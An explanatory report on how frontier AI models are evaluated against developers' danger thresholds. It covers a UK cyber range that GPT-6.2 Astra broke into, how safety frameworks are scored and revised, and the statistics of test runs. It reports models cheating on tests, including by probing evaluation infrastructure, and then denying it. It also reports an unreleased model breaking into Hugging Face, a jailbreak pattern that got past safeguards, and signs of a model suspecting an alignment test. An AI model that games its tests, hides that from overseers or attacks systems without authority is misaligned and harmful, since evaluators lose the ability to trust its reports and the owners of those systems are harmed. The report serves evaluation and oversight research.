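| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some reports compared those five hours with the five months people had spent building the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test is a different task from passing it, so the comparison doesn't show how much faster the model is than a human attacker.

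Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence of a high success rate on this network, since a model with a true rate of 78 per cent would have only about a one in 20 chance of a perfect score. The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, is weaker evidence of what that model can do. The institute noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts, and its earlier research had found that raising the limit on computing changes how capable a model appears. Still, under the conditions of this test, Sol did far worse than its successors.

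The way the models got into the network also impressed the institute. The models treated it as an open research problem. Constantin reports that they tested their own ideas about how to get in and made or fixed the tools they needed. No model had worked like this in the institute's earlier range tests.

The institute then concluded that the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability. The institute had designed and run the test, but it cited OpenAI's threshold for the level of danger.

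Whether it was right depends on the wording of that threshold. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions, one of which concerns zero-day exploits for many critical systems. Zero Energy can't test that condition because it is a single simulated network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, describes more relevant tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, which Irregular calls Elite.

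Zero Energy is a much better test of the other condition, which requires a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. The models started with a general objective and no planted route, so they had to find their own. It is less clear whether the attack was end-to-end and whether the target was hardened.

A mistake in setting up the range gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so the test did not cover quite the whole attack. The models had no login details, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold, and getting that foothold can be a difficult part of a real attack. In the next version, the institute plans to test the two stages separately, starting one outside the network and the other inside it.

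Zero Energy can reasonably be called hardened, since experts reviewed it and it had automated security controls. But it had no security team to notice an intruder and respond, as a large company with valuable secrets normally would. The models spent a median of 15 or 42 hours in the network with nobody looking for them, so the test doesn't show whether they could avoid detection. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer places to attack but also less to search.

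Other features of the test made the attack harder than a real one. The models had no internet access, which a criminal would have. The institute also regards the result as a minimum, because one range can't reveal everything a model can do.

On balance, the institute's conclusion is reasonable. The evidence fits OpenAI's condition about end-to-end attacks well enough to support a rating the company had already given. It would be less convincing if OpenAI had denied that the models were Critical, because the company could then have pointed to the missing defenders and the setup error. But OpenAI had announced the rating for Astra on 1 September and included one for GPT-6.2 Astra in the documents it published with the model on 17 November, so agreement was easy for both sides. A dispute over a model that a developer had placed below its threshold would be better evidence of how independent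 the institute can be.

The result also doesn't show what members of the public can do with either model, because they use them with the safeguards on. The figures for those safeguards come from OpenAI's own tests, in which Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still got past Astra's refusals, but OpenAI has other protections, such as monitoring and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told the Guardian that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access.

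The British government mainly responded by warning possible victims. The National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Constantin reports that the centre told them to reassess now how well they could withstand an attack. The institute published its result two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and it had no power to delay the release.

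The institute expects to test other companies' models on Zero Energy. It will be able to compare the models directly, but it won't be able to reuse its verdict. If a Google model broke into Zero Energy in every run, for example, the institute would still need an uplift study to say whether the model had reached Google's threshold.

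## Are developers' thresholds good enough to test against?

The UK institute could compare its Zero Energy result with OpenAI's Critical threshold because OpenAI had described a kind of attack that testers can reproduce. Evaluators who use a vaguer threshold can't make that comparison, however good their test is. The case for using declared thresholds therefore depends on how well developers have written them.

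### What auditors expect of a criterion

Auditors have the same problem when they check something other than financial accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions. ISAE 3000, the international standard for this work, allows the company under review to supply the criteria, but auditors must decide whether those criteria are suitable before using them. They look for five qualities:

- A relevant criterion leads to a verdict that helps readers make a decision.
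- A complete criterion leaves out nothing that could reasonably change that decision.
- A reliable criterion gives reasonably consistent results when different auditors use it in similar circumstances.
- A neutral criterion is free from bias.
- An understandable criterion leads to a verdict whose meaning is clear to readers.

Auditors can usually presume that criteria are suitable if they come from a law or from a recognized expert body that followed an open process. They can't presume this of a company's own criteria, and AI evaluators shouldn't presume it of the thresholds developers declare.

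A threshold can easily achieve one of these qualities at the expense of another. Any two evaluators would agree on whether a model had scored 80 per cent on a public quiz, so that threshold would be very reliable, but it would reveal little about danger. "Severe harm" is a relevant threshold, but evaluators could disagree about whether a model had reached it. Developers have mostly made the second mistake, choosing relevant thresholds that are hard to apply reliably.

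### How twelve frameworks scored

The most detailed check of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

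A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion. Zero meant the company didn't mention the subject, and 50 meant it described a structured approach with important gaps. Saying the company "may consider" a step earned less than promising to take it. One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all 780 scores.

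The totals were low, with a median of 18 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42 scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Cohere came last with 8. The paper also includes a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |
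| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks, including thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is more useful here than the median. A company with poor governance could improve it a great deal by copying its rivals, but copying wouldn't help as much with thresholds, because no company has written very good ones. An external evaluator who tests against declared thresholds therefore relies on the part of the frameworks that the industry as a whole does worst.

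Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Without that definition, outsiders can't tell whether a capability threshold is in the right place, so the thresholds do poorly on relevance. They also do poorly on completeness, because no company scored above 10 per cent on looking for kinds of danger that nobody had yet identified, and most did not explain why they had left out known ones. Plans for keeping control of a misaligned model mostly described future research.

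Stelling and colleagues deliberately scored the frameworks against an aspirational standard, taken from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, so a score of 18 per cent doesn't mean that a company is doing 18 per cent of what is feasible today. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The paper discloses this and gives the reasons for each score, so readers can check whether the scoring was generous.

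A bigger limitation is that the study scores documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them. Rankings also change when assessors look beyond the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

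The study also measures whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company can score well with a precise threshold that is far too high to be safe. The low scores are still good evidence that many thresholds are vague.

### The same risk in different words

Each threshold's wording shows more clearly what an evaluator could do with it. The table gives the current thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and those of Meta and Microsoft as METR and Stelling et al. recorded them in 2025.

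| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: enables a novice to create a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to create a dangerous new one, or does all the engineering itself | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets | High: equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer |
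| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training; or replaces the scarce specialists needed for a new weapon | No threshold in its main policy | Replaces all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost; or AI progress doubles in speed |
| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | AI progress accelerates substantially; or a model can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities |
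| Meta | Three outcomes, from known weapons for less skilled groups to new ones for experts | Automatically breaks into a fully patched corporate network | None |
| Microsoft | Four levels, set by the user's skill and whether the weapon is new | Four levels for offensive operations | Four levels, as part of "advanced autonomy" |

No Chinese company appears because Stelling and colleagues found none with a published framework. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI promised frameworks at Seoul but did not deliver them, and Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments. Some of the strongest downloadable models come from China, so an evaluator who relied only on developers' declared thresholds would have none to test many of these models against.

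The biological thresholds are the closest to being usable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all distinguish known weapons from new ones and describe the user's education, so an evaluator knows whom to recruit for an uplift study. Some thresholds also set a fixed baseline, so that small gains from one model to the next still add up. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023.

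The thresholds still differ in ways that could change a verdict. Suppose a model helps a well-funded group of experts produce a known, high-impact agent in quantity. Meta describes almost exactly this danger. OpenAI's thresholds leave a gap here, because High concerns novices and Critical concerns new threats or models that do all the work themselves. Anthropic's two thresholds have a similar gap. Such a model would probably help novices too, but an evaluator would have to show that separately.

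Developers' thresholds differ much more for cyberattacks. Meta's describes an automated attack on a corporate network with up-to-date software and strong login checks, so a test like Zero Energy would be a reasonable starting point. Google DeepMind calls its threshold a capability level, but it works more like a risk threshold because it depends on expected harm. Two careful evaluators could therefore run the same tests and reach different verdicts.

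Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company presents as its framework for catastrophic risk, has no cyber threshold for evaluators to test against. METR's comparison lists cyber operations among the threats in version 2.2, which Anthropic has since replaced. The omission is hard to justify on capability grounds, since Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the UK institute's earlier cyber range. Anthropic may address cyberattacks in the separate compliance documents where it handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk.

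Some thresholds barely describe anything to test. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), one level concerns models that can understand their situation and get round basic oversight. A model reaches this level when the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without extra safeguards. Evaluation teams might disagree about how much testing would rule that out, or whether any amount could. A GovAI staff member calls the definition notably vague in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and points out that it isn't clear which evaluations would settle the matter. The post also notes that the company has two biological levels, one for "significant" harm and one for "severe" harm, but doesn't explain the difference between them.

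### Thresholds that only the company can check

The AI-research thresholds are more precise but depend on events inside the company. Anthropic's is the most detailed. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress is running at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation.

Anthropic explains doubling with an example. If a company triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods in a normal year, it makes a ninefold gain. At double the rate, it would make two years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (nine times nine). The baseline is the fastest progress Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

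An outsider can't measure any of this with a set of research tasks. The evaluator would need Anthropic's records of computing power, efficiency and staff output, and would have to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. Embedded evaluators might get that information, but evaluators testing through an ordinary interface would not.

In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified that the second route requires overall progress to accelerate. If AI tripled its researchers' productivity but a chip shortage cancelled out the gain, the model would not reach the threshold by that route. The requirement is sensible, because Anthropic wants to detect runaway improvement and there would be none. But the result would depend partly on chip supply, and an evaluator who correctly found that a model tripled researchers' productivity would have to report that it was below the threshold.

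Google DeepMind's first AI-research threshold comes even later. A model reaches that threshold when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has substantially accelerated as a result. The company has alert thresholds meant to warn it earlier, but the main threshold is a poor basis for a test before release because it describes something that has already happened.

OpenAI's comparison with a mid-career engineer is easier to picture. Evaluators could give the same assignments to the model and to engineers at that level, then compare their work. They would still have to estimate the effect of giving such help to every researcher at OpenAI. That effect could be much smaller than the individual results suggest if everyone is waiting for the same computers.

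Evaluators may also have to choose between two documents from the same company. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its official framework under California's law and aims to meet the baseline legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) describes the older Preparedness Framework as its foundation and says that framework includes practices that go beyond the law. If a promise appears only in the Preparedness Framework, breaking it may not violate the legal duty to follow a framework. An evaluator should therefore report which document it used.

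### How the thresholds have moved

Even a well-written threshold is a weak standard if the developer can move it when a model gets close. Companies have often revised their frameworks, and some changes tightened them while others loosened them.

Google DeepMind's latest revision is mostly stricter. Version 3.1, from April 2026, introduced levels that trigger an assessment before harm could become severe. It also raised the recommended protection for models that cross its misuse thresholds, with more attention to insiders and well-funded criminals. The company added a category for harmful manipulation in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists autonomy as a separate domain in 2024, but the current version has only the vaguer level for stealth and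 awareness.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, in the first revision since December 2023. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described a model able to convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had much the same evidence about persuasion but made opposite decisions within about five months, so how a model is judged on this risk depends on who built it.

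Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the same OpenAI revision removed the low and medium levels. That made the document simpler, but outsiders lost a way to see how quickly models were approaching the High level. Mowshowitz, however, thought OpenAI had strengthened the biological and chemical thresholds. OpenAI also began studying whether models can hide their abilities, copy themselves or undermine safeguards, though it had not yet developed threat models for these behaviors.

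Anthropic has made the largest change. Its policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with plans it expects to carry out alone and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow by itself.

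Some of Anthropic's thresholds also became narrower or higher. Version 2.2 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the current table covers only chemical and biological ones. In 2025 Anthropic had a threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. The current AI-research threshold requires a model to replace the entire research staff or help double the pace of progress. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier, more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. A separate row of the table, on misaligned models with access to sensitive systems, partly makes up for the higher threshold because it applies to less capable models.

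Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and commissions an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its procedures. If a model crosses the AI-research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public report, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly. Evaluators can learn more about Anthropic's models from these reports than from the old thresholds, but they have fewer firm promises to check.

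xAI's revision is the hardest to defend. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025, and the model's results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's limits. In August, xAI published a final framework without those thresholds. The draft was never a binding promise, and Stelling and colleagues don't report why xAI changed it, but an evaluator who had planned to use the thresholds would have lost them just as they became relevant.

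### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers also allow themselves to relax their requirements if competitors are less careful. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab*, 2025). It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

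Google DeepMind considers competitors' models when it judges the risk that remains after safeguards. If another public model is equally capable and easier to misuse, the company may conclude that releasing its own adds little danger. It can also lower the level of security it recommends against model theft if its model isn't meaningfully different from public models with weaker security. Meta includes a similar comparison in the threshold itself, which depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If Meta reads "uniquely" strictly, a model could fall below the threshold because a competitor released a similar one first.

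Anthropic, by contrast, promises that if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it promises to match or exceed their safety and to delay until it does. Neither promise applies when one careless competitor is about to catch up, which is when commercial pressure would be strongest. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but no reviewer could find it in breach of that.

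Anthropic makes a serious argument for these clauses. It reasons that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. A promise to stop regardless of what others do could therefore leave the world less safe. An evaluator can accept this reasoning and still find the clauses a problem for testing.

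To apply such a threshold, the evaluator has to know how capable the rivals' models are and how well their safeguards work. Much of that information is private, especially for unreleased models. The verdict can also change even if the model under test doesn't. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that judge themselves against one another could all weaken their standards together. These clauses make neutrality the thresholds' weakest point, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to believe that its rivals are careless.

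Anthropic has partly addressed this by promising that its Risk Reports will acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even when it thinks its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. If a report relies heavily on the comparison with rivals, it must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. Evaluators could adopt the first rule too, by publishing how dangerous a model is on its own and leaving the company to argue that the danger is acceptable given what rivals are doing.

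### Learning or retreat?

Developers accused of repeatedly moving their thresholds can fairly reply that they wrote the first ones before anyone had much experience testing for these dangers, so some were bound to be wrong. Anthropic (2026) presented its February rewrite as the result of more than two years of learning about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Replacing a useless threshold is also safer than keeping it for the sake of consistency.

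Anthropic's changelog gives plausible examples. In 2024 it stopped requiring a full assessment every three months, because the schedule had pushed staff to test often instead of improving the tests. It also stopped having its board approve specific evaluations in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too quickly. Its newer biological threshold is more specific than the one it replaced. It describes a team's money and training, the number of specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit from, and the scale of the possible disaster.

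Developers can give equally plausible reasons for weakening a standard, so the first thing to check is timing. A change made long before any model is near the threshold is less suspicious than one made when a release depends on it. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to resist, and about a week later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It argued that the threats in question came mainly from large numbers of users getting round safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That may well be correct, but the change would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it six months earlier.

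Evaluators could get better evidence about a revised threshold by judging the same test results under the old and new versions. If every model gets the same verdict, the revision was probably a clarification. If a dangerous model was under the old threshold but is over the new one, the company has learned something. If the only change is that the company's own next model moves from over the threshold to under it, the company should have to support the revision with evidence from outside its own staff. This comparison requires no new tests, but it works only if companies keep old versions available and record every change. Stelling and colleagues found that without such records, outsiders can't easily tell an improvement from a weakening.

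What a company gives up when it revises its rules can also help show why it revised them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced much wider monitoring of the company's models during training and testing, which uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. A company that only wanted to make its rules easier to satisfy would hardly have started with these measures.

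The changes came after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, later became the first model OpenAI rated Critical. The model that broke into Hugging Face had therefore done real damage without OpenAI rating it Critical.

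Most of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, according to Axios. When OpenAI rewrites it, evaluators will be able to check whether the new version would have required monitoring of the Hugging Face model before the break-in, which would show that OpenAI has learned from that failure. They can also check whether it places Astra below Critical without new evidence about what Astra can do, which would mean OpenAI has loosened its thresholds.

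## How the choice of criterion shapes what gets measured

Evaluators can't test a model for everything. They use their criterion to decide what to test, so it affects the result before they have any scores to judge.

To test a model against a developer's declared threshold, an evaluator only needs to determine whether the model is above or below it. An efficient evaluator starts with a rough test. If the model scores far above or below the threshold, that settles the question, and the evaluator can spend the remaining time on capabilities where the score is so close that a small error could change the verdict.

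Testing against a developer's own thresholds is a sensible use of effort if the developer has listed the right dangers and set the right thresholds. If the developer has left out a danger, such as the model deceiving its users, evaluators may spend more time refining a biology score while nobody tests for the missing danger.

Evaluators using an independent definition can measure how a model does on many harms and compare it with models from other companies, as the UK institute does in its work on fraud, persuasion and flattery. But an independent definition can also be narrow. The National Security Agency's threshold, for example, covers only hacking.

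### How many clean runs are enough?

If a model fails a task in all 10 of an evaluator's runs, that is weak evidence that it can't do the task.

If the model's true chance of success is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 10 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. By the usual convention, the evaluator rules out any value of *p* that makes this chance less than 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *p*)¹⁰ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.26, so 10 failures in a row don't rule out a model that succeeds about one time in four.

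The same formula gives the number of clean runs needed for a stronger claim. To rule out a success rate above 5 per cent, the evaluator needs ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4 runs, rounded up to 59.

| Runs without a success | Highest success rate not ruled out | Tries an attacker would need, on average, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 4 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 11 |
| 59 | 5% | 20 |
| 299 | 1% | 100 |

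A single success makes the job harder. With one success, the evaluator needs 93 runs to rule out a rate above 5 per cent.

Developers rarely say how often a model must succeed before it counts as having a capability. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, for example, describes what a model can do but gives no success rate. If one genuine success is enough, an evaluator can show that a model has crossed the threshold, but no number of failures can show that it hasn't. An evaluator who reports that a model is below a threshold should therefore state which success rate the test has ruled out.

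The success rate that matters depends on what an attacker can afford. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators consider the expected cost of each success, because a low success rate can still be dangerous if retrying is cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in the UK institute's Zero Energy test was $168 a run. At that price, a model that succeeded 5 per cent of the time would cost an attacker about $3,400 per success, which a criminal gang could easily pay.

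At the same price, 59 runs would cost about $10,000, so computing cost is not the main obstacle. Someone also has to read the logs, and the result covers only the task and set-up tested. Fifty-nine failures on one network are weak evidence that the model would fail on another network with different flaws. Evaluators could instead try 59 different networks once each, which would better measure the model's average success rate but could miss that the model breaks into one of them every time.

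Testing for more harms with a fixed number of runs makes each result less precise. An evaluator with 600 runs could spend them all on one capability and, if every run fails, rule out a success rate above 0.5 per cent. Spread over 20 harms, the same total allows 30 runs each and rules out only rates above 9.5 per cent. Testing for more harms also raises the risk of a false alarm. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. A broad profile is therefore better for identifying which harms need further testing than for clearing a model, and evaluators should repeat any alarming result with fresh runs.

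### When the model cheats on the test

Models often cheat, which makes their successes harder to count. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 frontier models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average. But some models had searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the evaluation's own files. Without those passes, the average fell to 26.1 per cent.

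If a developer had set a threshold at 35 per cent, whether the average model exceeded it would have depended on whether cheating counted. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 had a similar problem. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After METR's reviewers discounted the runs in which the model had cheated, the estimate fell to about six hours.

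An evaluator testing against a threshold for hacking ability would treat runs in which a model cheated mostly as errors to remove, since looking up an answer is not hacking. If the definition of harm includes loss of control, those runs may be the most important result, because the model ignored the limits people had set for it. Kouremetis found that strict instructions against cheating reduced it from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more, and the cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the evaluation's infrastructure. An evaluator who removed the cheated runs and reported only a cyber score would leave out both the cheating and its response to instructions.

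The UK institute has studied cheating as a subject in its own right, testing five frontier models for it on cyber tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

### Safeguards off and safeguards on

Evaluators also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. Testing without them shows what the model could do for someone who had bypassed or removed them, while testing with them shows what a user might actually get. The results can easily differ. A capable model that reliably refuses dangerous requests looks alarming in the first test and safe in the second. The reverse is true of a model that agrees to everything but gives useless advice.

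*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should report safety evaluations of their models both with and without safeguards. The researchers, from FAR.AI, studied four models, now obsolete. They didn't have access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

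| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous when evaluators measure only knowledge. If they measure only compliance, o1 looks much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, although someone who stole o1 and removed its safeguards would have a much more knowledgeable model than Gemini. Evaluators need both results to identify GPT-4o as the most worrying model to offer to the public and o1 as one whose weights need careful protection.

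Bowen and colleagues divided the models using cut-offs of 60 per cent for knowledge and 20 per cent for compliance, which they describe as arbitrary. Answering a chemistry quiz is also very different from making a weapon. The study is good evidence that the two tests can rank models differently, but it doesn't show which of the four models was too dangerous.

Evaluators should test against a developer's declared thresholds first with the model's safeguards off, then with them on. Most thresholds describe a capability, so the first test finds out whether the model has reached the level at which it needs safeguards. If it has, the developer has usually promised that its safeguards will be adequate, and the second test checks that promise. Evaluators who run only the first test can't tell whether the developer has kept it.

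An evaluator using an independent definition based on deaths or damage needs to test both how often attackers get past the safeguards and how much the model then helps them, because the likelihood of harm depends on both. For a model that anyone can download, the test of how much the model helps matters far more, since users can remove the safeguards themselves.

The results with safeguards on also depend on how hard the evaluators attack. In a test of GPT-5.5 described by OpenAI, the UK institute's experts built custom software around a single attack pattern, which got the model to produce forbidden cyber content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A less determined team might have reported that the safeguards worked. Because OpenAI supplied the requests, even this attack tested the safeguards against the developer's own list of what they should block.

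### Which claim does the test support?

Readers can easily mistake a result about one of these questions for a result about another. OpenAI's playbook therefore asks outside evaluators to name the claim that their test was designed to support, and sorts most claims into three kinds:

- A capability claim is about the most a model can do, so evaluators should give it the best tools and the largest budget that a capable user might plausibly have.
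- A comparison claim is about how models differ, so evaluators should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use the same tools or a set chosen in advance.
- A safeguard claim is about resistance to attack, so evaluators should use the strongest attack that the adversary in question could credibly make.

A test that suits one kind of claim, such as a comparison between models, can be poor for another, such as an estimate of what one model can do. Much depends on the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry. Using the same harness for every model makes a comparison fair, but that harness may lack a feature that one of the models needs. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the important parts available. An evaluator who left that feature out to keep the comparison fair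 would underestimate the model.

Results also depend on how many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, the model can use during a test. When the UK institute raised the limit on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound. A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but it can't show that the model remains below it.

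The evaluator should also report how they checked for problems that could distort the score, such as cheating, refusals, faulty tasks and answers the model had already seen in training. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, is harder to check for. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that a high score might lead its developer to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of those runs its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. None of the comparison runs showed such signs. The correct answers suggest that the model wasn't sandbagging in that test, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do if it didn't suspect one.

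A properly worded claim about a threshold might be that a model failed in all 59 runs on a named network, with its safeguards off and a limit of 100 million tokens, and that this rules out a success rate above 5 per cent under those conditions. Another team could test this claim, though it is clumsier than "below the threshold".

OpenAI has a stake in how outsiders test its models, and it asks them to include a baseline run with Codex, its own coding tool. This request is reasonable because many users will work with that tool. It matters more that the playbook doesn't try to settle how to evaluate misalignment, including how to measure how often a model misbehaves.

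Companies' claims about risk are hard to check, which is a problem whether evaluators use developers' thresholds or independent definitions of harm. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. Companies do report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model better behaved or only better at those tests. Cotra worries that people are talking about auditing such claims before the science can support it.

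### Gray Swan's common test

Even an imperfect measure can be useful for comparing models. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which applies the same tests to models from many developers. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, though some models have not been run on every benchmark.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs with cheating in each scenario, then averages those shares across the scenarios.

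| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences at the bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, but those near the top are less certain. In 125 runs, a rate of 0.8 per cent would be a single case of cheating. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, so its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Sol's or nearly as high as Gemini 4 Neon's measured rate.

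Testing against developers' declared thresholds would not have produced this table. OpenAI has no reason to test Grok against its own framework, which has no threshold for how often an agent may cheat. Rates also vary within a single company, with Google's models ranging from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. But the table doesn't show whether 4.1 per cent is acceptable, which would depend on whether the agent is tidying a spreadsheet or running a hospital's computers.

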